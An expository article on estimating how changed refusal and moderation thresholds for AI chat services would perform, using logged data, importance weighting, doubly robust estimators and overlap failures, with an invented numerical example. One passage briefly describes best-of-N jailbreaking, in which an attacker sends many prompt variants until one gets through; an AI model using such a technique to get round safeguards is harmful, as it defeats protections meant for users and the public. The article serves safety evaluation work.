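# Off-policy evaluation of moderation and refusal policies from AI deployment logs

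## What deployment logs record and what they leave out

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how a decision rule would perform, using data collected under a different rule. Researchers use it in medicine, social programme evaluation and recommender system design, where trying every candidate rule on real people would be expensive or dangerous. A policy here is any rule that takes a case and returns an action, possibly with some randomness. The rule that produced the data is the logging policy, and the untried rule is the target policy.

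Companies that run AI chat services face a fairly pure form of this problem. They refuse some requests, block some outputs, send some exchanges to human reviewers, and keep changing the rules for doing so. Anthropic, for example, changed the safety filters on its model Claude Fable 5 twice within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a looser one for biology. Before making such a change, a company would like to know what will happen under the new rule, but the records it starts with were made under the old one.

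### The contents of a log

Each step of a chat exchange can leave a record. The user sends a request, and a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful content, scores it. The service then answers, refuses, or answers and flags the exchange for attention. The log may also include the response, if there is one. For a small share of exchanges, a reviewer's judgment or an outside report arrives later. Microsoft runs classifiers over both prompts and completions on its Azure service and assigns harm categories and severity levels. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

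Between score and action there is often just a cut-off. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe commercial filters as functions that compute a risk score, let a text through if the score is at or below a fixed threshold, and suppress it otherwise. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells such filters.)

Logs record little about a refused request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request before any output, the customer's software receives the status "refusal", a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio", a count of input tokens, an output count of zero and an empty content field, so there is no response to examine. Anthropic uses the same status when the model itself declines. Anyone studying a change in the classifier's threshold has to separate the two kinds of refusal, because the threshold governs only the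 classifier's blocks.

Customers can have a declined request sent to another Claude model, often a less capable one, which adds a further action to "answer" and "refuse". After a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The action on a request then depends on earlier requests in the conversation as well as on its own score, so an analyst who looks at requests one by one will misread the rule.

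The old rule also affects which records are kept. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company does not keep API conversation content by default, but keeps it for 30 days for its most capable models and may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same two years for flagged chats and up to seven years for their classification scores. These limits are reasonable privacy protections, but they can leave evaluators with less data on unflagged exchanges than on flagged ones. If a report of misuse arrives ten weeks after an unflagged API exchange, there may be no record left to attach it to, while a flagged exchange from the same day may still be on file.

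Human judgments cover only a selected part of the logs. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read retained conversations with the company's most capable models, and review happens only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. Research datasets can be narrower still. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. Someone planning misuse may well prefer one of these excluded channels.

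### Notation and an invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A service receives 1,000,000 requests a month, and its classifier scores each one between 0 and 1. The service refuses every request that scores 0.8 or more, or 10,000 a month. Its managers are considering a looser rule that would refuse only requests scoring 0.9 or more. The service would then answer 6,000 more requests a month, with scores spread evenly from 0.8 to 0.9. The outcome of interest is confirmed misuse after an answer, and its rate is 12% among answered requests that score just below 0.8. The example also assumes that the service eventually learns the outcome of every request it answers, which no real service can do.

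X denotes everything recorded about a request before the service acts, including its score, and A denotes the action. For each possible action a, the potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the service took that action. Every request has both a Y(answer) and a Y(refuse), but the log can record only the one for the action the service took.

The logging policy is π₀, and π₀(a | x) is the probability that it takes action a when the request looks like x. This probability is the propensity. In the example all propensities are 0 or 1: the service refuses with certainty from 0.8 upwards and answers with certainty below. The target policy π has the same form with the cut-off at 0.9. Its policy value is the average outcome if it handled all the traffic:

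V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

or, for a rule that involves chance,

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ].

The outcome in the example is a harm, so a lower value is better.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses essentially this set-up. Overlap means that every action the target policy might take had a positive probability under the logging policy in the same kind of case (wherever π(a | x) > 0, also π₀(a | x) > 0). Most of the field relies on this condition, because standard estimators reweight or extrapolate from logged cases in which the service took the action in question. In the example, both rules answer below 0.8 and refuse from 0.9 upwards. The 6,000 requests in between make up the no-overlap region, where the target policy always answers and the logging policy never did.

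A refused request produces no answer to misuse, so Y(refuse) = 0 by definition. The two policy values therefore differ only through the 6,000:

V(π) = V(π₀) + 0.006 · m,

where 0.006 is 6,000 divided by 1,000,000 and m is the share of those requests that would end in confirmed misuse if the service answered them. The log supplies everything in this equation except m. The 12% figure is a clue to m but comes from other requests, ones that the classifier rated less dangerous.

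### Selective labels

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through or sent to review. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In the standard example, a judge deciding bail sees a defendant's criminal history but can learn whether he reoffends before trial only by releasing him. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media content moderation as a field with the same structure, along with medical testing, hiring and lending.

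*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data learns P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y | X). Here Y is the outcome, X is what is on record, and D = 1 marks the cases where the human decision allowed the outcome to be observed. If judges are any good at assessing risk, the defendants they release are safer than detained defendants with the same paperwork, so the model will underestimate the risk of releasing the detained ones.

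*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = Z · Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the case was open to observation and 0 otherwise. A recorded zero can therefore mean either that nothing bad happened or that nobody could have seen it. In a moderation log, a refused request with no recorded misuse has the same label as a harmless request that the service answered. For the refused request, the zero is a correct entry for Y(refuse) but gives no information about Y(answer).

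Refusal filters are easier to evaluate than bail decisions in one respect. Judges may act on things they saw in the courtroom that nobody wrote down, and an analyst can't find out what the same judge would have decided under a different procedure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, contrasts this with fully automated systems, whose inputs are usually known exactly and which an analyst can rerun on old cases. The invented service can use its stored requests to work out what the 0.9 rule would have done with each one. It loses this advantage wherever people make the decision, such as when a reviewer hears an appeal or chooses which flagged exchange to open.

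### What a rule change affects

Discussions of a new filter often conflate three quantities that need different evidence: how often the rule refuses or flags (the firing rate), what the affected responses would have said (response content), and what people do after an answer or a refusal (subsequent behaviour).

The firing rate takes almost no work to compute if the log holds a score for every request. Counting is enough, and in the example refusals drop from 10,000 to 4,000 a month as long as the traffic stays the same. A retrained classifier takes more work because someone has to run it over stored text. Company announcements often give this kind of number. The August 2026 change to Fable 5 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and the company also verified that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. Neither check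 measures misuse among the newly answered requests. The old logs could not have provided much evidence about that misuse either, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Those logs would instead contain the fallback model's answers and whatever people did with them.

The log of a refused request contains no response, but a company can generate one later by replaying the stored request through the model. Williams and colleagues did this for whole conversations, regenerating the next response with a candidate model. They note that a single regenerated turn may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns. Reviewers, or a language model acting as judge, can then grade the text. Kuamr and colleagues also work with grades of text. They define residual risk as the probability that a filter passes a text given that the text is harmful, and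 the false positive rate as the probability that it rejects one that is safe. Both require a test set with known labels. Neither is the same as the 12% in the example, which is the share of answered requests that end in misuse and depends heavily on how common malicious users are at that score.

What people do after receiving a response is the hardest thing to observe, and it is usually the reason for having the rule. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that evaluators should treat predictions, decisions and outcomes separately, because a system can predict accurately and still fail to improve anybody's life. They focus on courts, hospitals and schools rather than online platforms, but the distinction applies here too. A response graded as dangerous may go to a toxicologist who needed it, or to a teenager who loses interest.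 A response that looks harmless can supply the last detail somebody needs for a harmful plan.

Writing the outcome of a request as Y(a) assumes that it depends only on the action taken on that request and not, as D'Amour spells out, on how the decision was made or what happened to other requests. Attackers routinely violate this assumption. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as a reason for retaining data, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, so whether any one attempt matters depends on what happened to the others.

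People also respond to the rule itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who sees outcomes only for cases above a threshold, in a population that shifts with the model in use. A chat service that becomes known for answering more chemistry questions will presumably receive more of them. V(π), calculated over last month's requests, is the new rule's value on that month's traffic, which may differ from next month's.

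### Loosening and tightening

D'Amour once advised a microlending company that wanted to compare a machine-learning system with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan and the system predicted a default, the company could simply check the repayment record to see which was right. It had no repayment record for loans that the officers had refused but the system would have approved.

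A service that wants to loosen a refusal rule is in the second position. It needs misuse outcomes for requests it has always refused, which in the example means all 6,000. A longer or larger log doesn't help, because another year under the 0.8 rule would add about 72,000 refused requests in the same score band and no answered ones.

The log only partly shows what a stricter rule would do. If the service lowered its cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7, it could look up every request that scored between the two, read the answers it gave and count the confirmed misuse. That count is the harm the stricter rule would have prevented, provided that the people refused would not have got the same help by rewording the request or going elsewhere. But the service refused nobody in that band, so the log cannot show how many would have rephrased, given up on legitimate work or left for a competitor.

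Research on lending ignores this gap by convention. The framework that D'Amour discusses, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, gives the outcome of a denied loan a fixed, known value and then ignores it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calls the cost of rejection unknowable, except possibly where it is the same for everyone. The example also assigns a fixed value when it sets Y(refuse) to zero, which is legitimate as long as misuse is the only outcome under study. This convention is poorly suited to the wider decision, since the usual complaint against a strict filter is the burden it puts on legitimate users. The stricter cybersecurity filter of June 2026 blocked the bypass technique that had prompted it in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic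 could have counted those extra flags in advance by replaying old traffic, but no log showed how much they would disrupt programmers' work. That disruption also depends on how good the substitute is, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to another model.

A deterministic threshold always treats the same score in the same way, so its logs contain no outcomes for the decisions that a looser or stricter rule would change. A looser rule answers where π₀(answer | x) = 0, and a stricter rule refuses where π₀(refuse | x) = 0. Analysts are often willing to assume a value for a refusal, but nobody should assume one for an answer to a dangerous request. Wei reports a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a deterministic threshold can make later policies worse than they need to be, whereas a logging policy that keeps some chance of accepting every kind of case allows the best policy to be learned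 from its data.

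## Estimates from logs with randomised decisions

A service can get some evidence about the requests it refuses by answering a small random sample of them. Suppose the invented service keeps its cut-off at 0.8 but answers a random 5% of the requests that score between 0.8 and 0.9. Of the 6,000 such requests in a month, it answers 300, and 45 of those answers lead to confirmed misuse. Each answered request represents 20 requests in the band, so answering all of them would lead to an estimated 45 / 0.05 = 900 cases of confirmed misuse. This gives an estimate of about 15% for the unknown m in the earlier equation for V(π).

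This method, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), comes from survey statistics. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) showed how to estimate a population total when some members are more likely to be sampled than others, by dividing each sampled value by its chance of selection and adding the results.

### Why the weighting works

For a log of n requests, the IPS estimate of the policy value is

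V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · Yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

The importance weight wᵢ is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. In the band, the target policy always answers, so an answered request has weight 1/0.05 = 20 and a refused one has weight 0. Everywhere else the two policies agree, so the weight is 1.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, take all requests with the same recorded features x. The average of w · Y among them is

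Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a].

The two π₀ terms cancel, which leaves Σₐ π(a | x) · E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a]. If the action is independent of the potential outcome given x, the last factor equals E[Y(a) | X = x]. Averaging over x then gives V(π).

The cancellation requires overlap, because a propensity of zero would mean dividing by zero, and the propensity in the formula must be the one the service actually used. The last step requires that there be no hidden common causes, which are unrecorded facts that influence both the action and the outcome.

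*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the danger of a hidden common cause with a comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. But doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting can correct the overall comparison only if the records include stone size. In that case, IPS with a separate propensity for each size puts surgery at about 83% and the other procedure at 78%, reversing the raw ranking.

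Randomisation removes this worry because a random number generator shares no causes with anyone's recovery or intention to misuse an answer. The 5% draw therefore has a protection that is missing when a reviewer lets flagged requests through on instinct, even if she also lets through 5%.

### How the error grows

The estimate of 900 has a standard error of about 130, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 640 to 1,160. The calculation is short. Let M be the number of requests in the band that would lead to misuse if answered, and p the share that the service answers. Each of the M requests has probability p of adding 1/p to the estimate and otherwise adds nothing, which gives it a variance of (1 − p)/p. The standard error of the total is therefore

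√( M · (1 − p) / p ).

With M = 900:

| Share answered at random | Requests answered | Expected misuse cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 450 | 30 |
| 5% | 300 | 45 | 131 |
| 1% | 60 | 9 | 298 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 4.5 | 423 |

At 0.5%, each observed case counts as 200, so the estimate moves in steps of 200. The chance of observing two cases or fewer, and so estimating a total of 400 or less, is about one in six. The chance of observing none and estimating zero is about 1%. Ten months of logs at 0.5% would bring the error back to about 130 if traffic stayed the same. These figures assume that requests are independent. If a handful of users sent most of the 6,000 requests, the true error would be larger.

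A small p is attractive because the 45 cases of misuse in the experiment are real harms that the old rule would have prevented. How to choose which requests to randomise is a design question that comes later.

The same 300 answers can evaluate many rules. To estimate the value of a cut-off of 0.85, for example, the service counts only the misuse cases that scored below it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) compares this with running a separate live experiment for each of K candidate rules. With a fixed amount of traffic, the error bound for K separate experiments grows roughly with the square root of K, while the bound for K estimates from one randomised log grows only with the logarithm of K.

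Bottou and colleagues tested the approach on Bing, where an ad had to reach a minimum score to appear in the more prominent part of the results page. Over five weeks and 22 million result pages, they multiplied this threshold by a random factor that fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From these logs they estimated the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page under a threshold about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results on separate traffic where Bing had lowered the threshold. The uncertainty rose sharply for thresholds outside the range the random factor had covered.

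That is good evidence for the method, but in an easier setting than moderation. Clicks arrive within seconds and in large numbers, whereas misuse is rare and often discovered late, if at all. The Bing estimates also excluded, by design, any reaction by users or advertisers to the new threshold.

### Self-normalised IPS

IPS estimates can add up to the wrong number of requests when the random draw picks more or fewer than expected. Suppose the 5% draw from a band of 6,000 requests picks 330 instead of 300, and 45 of those answers lead to misuse. IPS counts each answer 20 times, so it estimates 900 cases of misuse and, from the other 285 answers, 5,700 harmless requests, for a total of 6,600 instead of 6,000.

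The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ · Yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Within the band, the self-normalised estimate is the misuse rate among answered requests, 45/330 or 13.6%, which scales up to 818 cases of misuse and 5,182 harmless requests. This estimate has two properties that plain IPS lacks. As Swaminathan and Joachims point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, it always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, and adding a constant to every outcome shifts it by exactly that constant.

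Self-normalised IPS needs the same conditions as plain IPS. Unlike plain IPS, it is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. How much it reduces the standard error depends on the outcome being measured. For misuse at 15%, the standard error falls only from 131 to about 121. If the service instead counted helpful answers, and 90% of answers were helpful, the error would fall from 320 to about 100, because most of the noise in plain IPS would come from random variation in the number of requests answered.

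The analyst should normalise within the band. Normalising over the whole log leaves the correction with almost no effect, because the 994,000 records with weight 1 far outnumber the 300 that matter.

### Adding a model of the outcome

The direct method uses a prediction in place of weights. An analyst fits a model μ̂(x, a) of the expected outcome of action a on a request like x, then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

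V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) · μ̂(Xᵢ, a).

This estimate is right if the model's errors average out to zero over the cases and actions that the target policy produces. It doesn't need randomisation, and its variance is usually much lower than that of IPS because it never multiplies an outcome by 20. However, the model learns mostly from cases that the target policy treats the same way as the old one. In the example, a model fitted to ordinary answered requests might extend the 12% misuse rate just below 0.8 to the whole band. It would then predict 720 cases, which is 180 too few, and nothing in the old log would reveal the error.

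Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought to policy evaluation an estimator that combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) · μ̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

For the band, the flat 12% model predicts 720 cases of misuse overall and 36 among the 300 answered requests. The service observed 45, which is 9 more than predicted. Those 9 scale up to 9/0.05 = 180, so the corrected total is 720 + 180 = 900.

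The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct, because its bias is the average product of the two errors. Suppose the log records a propensity of 5% when the true figure was 4%. IPS would then give 720 cases on average instead of 900, an error of 180. The flat 12% model alone is also off by 180. With the same wrong propensity and model, the doubly robust estimator would give 864 on average, an error of only 36. The proof assumes that the analyst fits the model on separate data, such as the other half of the log. The estimator still needs overlap, because it cannot correct the model's predictions for requests that the service never answers.

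A good model also reduces the variance. The flat 12% model lowers the standard error only from 131 to about 121, because it assigns the same risk to every request in the band. A better model that could separate 1,000 requests with an 80% risk of misuse from 5,000 with a 2% risk would lower it to about 70. The error can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model can't predict which of the 80% cases will result in misuse.

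Dudík, Langford and Li tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they chose one action at random and hid the outcomes of the others. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. The direct method, with a simple linear model, had a much larger bias. Every action had the same known probability of being chosen, which is about the best case for any method that uses weights.

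The simplest doubly robust estimator uses a model that predicts the same number for every request, and it is closely related to self-normalisation. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with the best choice of that number, this estimator is at least as accurate as self-normalised IPS in large samples. The two are equal in the example because every request in the band has the same propensity, and the gain appears when propensities vary with risk. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

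### Effective sample size and clipping

A service might well prefer to answer a smaller share of requests at higher scores. If it answers 5% of the 3,000 requests scoring between 0.8 and 0.85, but only 0.5% of the 3,000 scoring between 0.85 and 0.9, it has 150 answers with weight 20 and 15 answers with weight 200, and those 15 dominate the estimate.

Effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and the usual formula is

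ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

With 300 answers of equal weight, the effective sample size (ESS) of the band is 300. With the mixed design, the service answered 165 requests, but the ESS is only 6,000² / (150 · 20² + 15 · 200²), or about 55.

The effective sample size formula approximates a ratio of two variances that analysts can rarely compute. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives the formula and lists what the approximation loses. The formula ignores the outcome, so it gives the same figure for an outcome that can be estimated well from the data and one that can't. It also never falls below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite and the data are useless. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also treats the figure as unreliable when the largest weights have a very heavy tail. A service that answers at least 0.5% of every kind of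 request avoids infinite variance, since no weight can exceed 200.

For moderation logs, the more serious problem is that the ESS does not account for the outcome. In the original 5% design, the ESS over all 1,000,000 requests is about 898,000, but everything the service knows about the band comes from 300 answers. Reporting one ESS for the whole log will therefore badly mislead the people deciding on the new rule.

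Clipping is the standard remedy for very large weights. In its simplest form, the analyst replaces any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. Suppose each half of the band in the mixed design would produce 450 cases of misuse, and the analyst clips weights at 100. The standard error falls from 313 to 176, but the expected estimate also falls, from 900 to 675. Clipping slightly reduces the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, from 313 to 286.

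That comparison treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but underestimating harm is worse here. Clipping the weights can only lower the estimated number of harms, and it lowers it most for the riskiest requests, where the service randomised least, so it will make a looser rule look safer than it is.

Bottou and colleagues use a version that drops records whose weights exceed the limit, then adds the least and the most that the dropped region could contribute. In the mixed design, this gives 450 cases from the lower half of the band plus between 0 and 3,000 from the upper half, for a range of 450 to 3,450 before sampling error. Randomising more in the dropped region would narrow this range, while collecting more data of the same kind would reduce the sampling error. In practice they set the limit at the fifth largest weight, though they acknowledge that the theory requires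 choosing it before seeing the data.

### Recording propensities at the time of the decision

All the weighted estimates depend on the probability with which the service chose each action, which is easy to save at the time of the decision and often impossible to recover afterwards. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call the ideal of storing this exact probability "perfect logging". They add that engineering constraints make a perfect estimate of the old policy rare in complex web applications.

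Agarwal and colleagues, who built a system at Microsoft for making and logging randomised decisions, describe how reconstruction fails. A log may store a pointer to a database entry instead of the value, and another process may update the entry before anyone analyses it. In the moderation example, a request that originally scored 0.79 might score 0.82 under this month's classifier. An analyst who reran the classifier would assign a propensity of 5% to an answer that the service had been certain to give, and would weight it by 20 instead of 1.

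Later steps in the system can also override the random draw. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and typical systems would record the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. A moderation service has the same problem if the draw selects 5% of requests for an answer and a second filter then blocks one in five of those. The log records a propensity of 5%, but the true propensity is 4%, as in the case above where the IPS estimate was off by 180.

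Swaminathan and Joachims suggest checking that the average weight is close to 1. With 240 answers instead of 300, the average in the band is 0.8, and chance alone would seldom move it outside the range 0.89 to 1.11. Self-normalised IPS would correct the estimate if the second filter blocked requests at random, because a constant error in the propensities cancels out. Nothing would correct it if the filter always blocked the most dangerous requests, because their true propensity of being answered would be zero.

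Outcomes need similar care because some kinds take longer to arrive than others. Agarwal and colleagues wait a fixed time after every decision and record a default value, such as zero, if no outcome has arrived. If misuse reports take weeks, an evaluator who waits only a short time would record many harmful answers as harmless.

Propensities are hardest to reconstruct when the action is a whole piece of text. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recomputed the probabilities of logged responses by running them back through language models. One of their target policies was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log, but it was 26%. A refusal rule is much easier to log, because its propensity is a single number that the service sets itself. Agarwal and colleagues also derive each random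 draw from the request's identifier, which lets an engineer rerun the decision later and confirm that the recorded propensity was the one used.

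## Two ways in which overlap fails

The weighted estimates depended on the random 5% of answers in the band between 0.8 and 0.9. Without them, the band has no overlap. Overlap can also hold in theory but fail in practice. This happens when the action is a whole written response, because two language models may both be able to produce a given text, but one of them almost never does.

### Fixed thresholds

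Rules that allow no exceptions are common outside moderation too. In *DOLCE*, Tamano (2025) mentions clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show certain ads unless set criteria are met.

IPS divides by the propensity, but it runs without an error here because a log contains only actions that the service took, and those all have positive propensities. Each of the 6,000 records in the band shows a refusal, which had probability 1 under the old rule and has probability 0 under the new one, so its weight is 0/1 = 0. Every other record has weight 1. The estimate therefore leaves out the band and exactly equals today's misuse rate. It would be the same for a cut-off of 0.85, or for a rule that refused nothing.

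The size of the bias follows from the earlier derivation if one drops the assumption of overlap. Let μ(x, a) be the expected outcome of action a on requests like x. The propensities cancel only for actions that can appear in the log, so

E[V̂_IPS] = E[ Σ_{a: π₀(a | X) > 0} π(a | X) · μ(X, a) ].

Subtracting V(π) gives

bias = −E[ Σ_{a: π₀(a | X) = 0} π(a | X) · μ(X, a) ],

a result that appears in Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. In the example the bias is −0.006 · m. If m is 15%, IPS misses 900 cases of misuse a month.

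IPS in effect treats every missing outcome as zero, so the estimate depends on how outcomes are coded. If the analyst records misuse as 1 and its absence as 0, IPS forecasts no extra cases of misuse from the 6,000 requests in the band, but if the codes are reversed, it forecasts 6,000. Sachdeva and colleagues found the same problem in simulated logs, where changing the reward scale from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0 made the policies they trained with IPS much worse.

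Self-normalised IPS doesn't depend on the coding, but it relies on a different unsupported assumption. Dividing by 994,000 instead of 1,000,000 amounts to assuming that the band's misuse rate equals the average for all other traffic, including the safest requests the service receives.

The error matters most when an analyst uses the estimates to choose among many rules. New answers appear to cause no misuse, so if answering has any benefit, the loosest rule on the list will look best. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by the range of the reward times the largest share of unsupported actions in any candidate policy. They also point out that logging policies tend to avoid actions with bad results, so the actions missing from a log are likely to be the harmful ones.

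The average weight reveals the gap, because its expected value falls below 1 by the share of the target policy's actions that the logging policy would never take. Sachdeva and colleagues call this share the support divergence. In the example the share is 0.006, so the expected average weight is 0.994. That would pass most informal checks for being close to 1, although the missing 0.6% contains the entire effect of the new rule on misuse. The check also measures only the size of the gap, not the outcomes in it.

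### Outcome models in the no-overlap region

Without the random answers, an outcome model will still produce an estimate for the band, but nothing in the log can be used to correct it. Every record in the band has weight 0, so the doubly robust estimate stays at the 720 cases that the flat 12% model predicts. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is then the model's average error on the unsupported actions.

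Testing the model on held-out records doesn't solve this, because those records also come from requests the service answered. Suppose every request for step-by-step synthesis instructions scores above 0.8, so the service has never answered one. A model trained on answered requests then has no data on how risky these requests are. It could predict misuse very well below 0.8 and be far off above it. Khan and colleagues call the assumption that a model will extrapolate accurately "strong and unverifiable".

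Extrapolation can still turn out well. Sachdeva and colleagues simulated logs from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, removing every action whose propensity was below 1%. Their outcome models happened to be good, and the doubly robust method was among the best performers. Its performance dropped substantially when they withheld input features to make the models worse. They could tell the good case from the bad one because their test set contained the outcomes of every action, including those the simulated service never took. A moderation team has no such test set for requests it always refuses.

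### Whole responses as actions

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities, so the importance weight is a product too:

w = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T.

Here T is the number of tokens, and r_t is the target model's probability of token t divided by the logging model's, both given the request and the text so far. If a response has 300 tokens and the ratios have a geometric mean of 0.97, its weight is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.0001.

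When overlap holds, the weights average 1 over the log, so if most are tiny, a few must be enormous. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each token the logging model writes is equally likely to have a ratio of 1.243 or 0.757. These ratios average exactly 1, and their geometric mean is 0.97. About 98% of 300-token responses in the log would then have a weight below 1. More than half of the target model's responses of that length would contain at least 186 high-ratio tokens, but only about one in 50,000 logged responses would. The average squared weight would be about 30 million, so an effective sample size of one would require roughly 30 million logged responses.

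Researchers who train language models on responses from an earlier version of the model have the same difficulty. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the weight's variance grows exponentially with response length. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, which would be 0.97 in the example. The geometric mean is much more stable, but it is no longer the importance weight. It would assign 0.97 to both a 30-token response whose true weight is 0.40 and a 300-token response whose true weight is 0.0001.

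Another option is to weight each token by its own ratio. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this omits the correction for the preceding text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting estimates are unbiased for a different objective from the original. These compromises may be acceptable in training, but an evaluator who wants the policy value needs the full product of the token ratios.

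Adding an outcome model is of limited help when nearly all weights are close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) analyses the doubly robust estimator in this case. The correction almost disappears and the estimate keeps most of the model's error, except in the rare samples where one huge weight distorts it. Both *OTROPE* and *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) propose matching responses by similarity of meaning instead, which works only if similar texts have similar outcomes.

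### Answering or refusing as the action

A change to a refusal threshold doesn't need these weights, as long as the same model writes the answers under both rules. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the text y when it answers request x. Then

w = [π(answer | x) · p(y | x)] / [π₀(answer | x) · p(y | x)] = π(answer | x) / π₀(answer | x).

The probability of the text cancels out of the weight, so in the 5% experiment the weight is 20 whether the answer has 30 tokens or 300. Similarly, in Kiyohara and colleagues' setup, a policy chooses a prompt, an unchanged language model writes the text, and the standard weight depends only on the choice of prompt.

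The cancellation requires the same model with the same instructions and sampling settings. If any of these change, the analyst has to assume that answers are interchangeable, so that for a given kind of request the expected outcome of an answer is the same whichever model wrote it. This assumption is often doubtful for misuse. Suppose the service had a less capable model write the 300 experimental answers as a precaution. The 45 cases of misuse would then measure the risk of that model's answers, and the main model might give an attacker considerably more help. A similar problem arises if "answer" covers both full instructions and general safety advice, and the new rule changes the proportion of each.

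Treating the action as a choice between answering and refusing solves only the problem of long texts. If the threshold is fixed, π₀(answer | x) is still 0 throughout the band.

### A lower limit on the error

Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit for the standard error of importance-weighted estimates, which they call the coverage-limited efficiency bound:

SE ≥ ( σ_T · α / √(β · n) ) · √(1 + χ²).

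The subscript T now stands for a region, a set of request–response pairs that matter for the target policy. The other terms are:

- α, the share of the target policy's output that falls in the region;
- β, the share of the logging policy's output that falls in it;
- n, the number of logged records;
- σ_T, the smallest standard deviation that the outcome has for any fixed request and response in the region;
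- χ², the chi-squared divergence between the two policies inside the region, which is 0 if they spread their output across it in the same way.

About βn logged records fall in the region, and they must represent a share α of the target policy's output, so their weights average α/β. Summing βn independent errors of size σ_T · α/β and dividing by n gives the first factor, σ_T · α / √(βn).

Poor coverage raises the minimum error through the coverage factor α/√β. If α = 0.9 and the logging policy also puts 90% of its output in the region, the factor is 0.9/√0.9, or about 0.95. If the logging policy puts only 1% there, the factor is 0.9/√0.01 = 9. The minimum error is then about 9.5 times as large, and reducing it to the previous level would take 90 times as many records. The minimum error grows without bound as β approaches zero. When β is exactly zero, the estimate instead has the bias of the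 fixed-threshold case.

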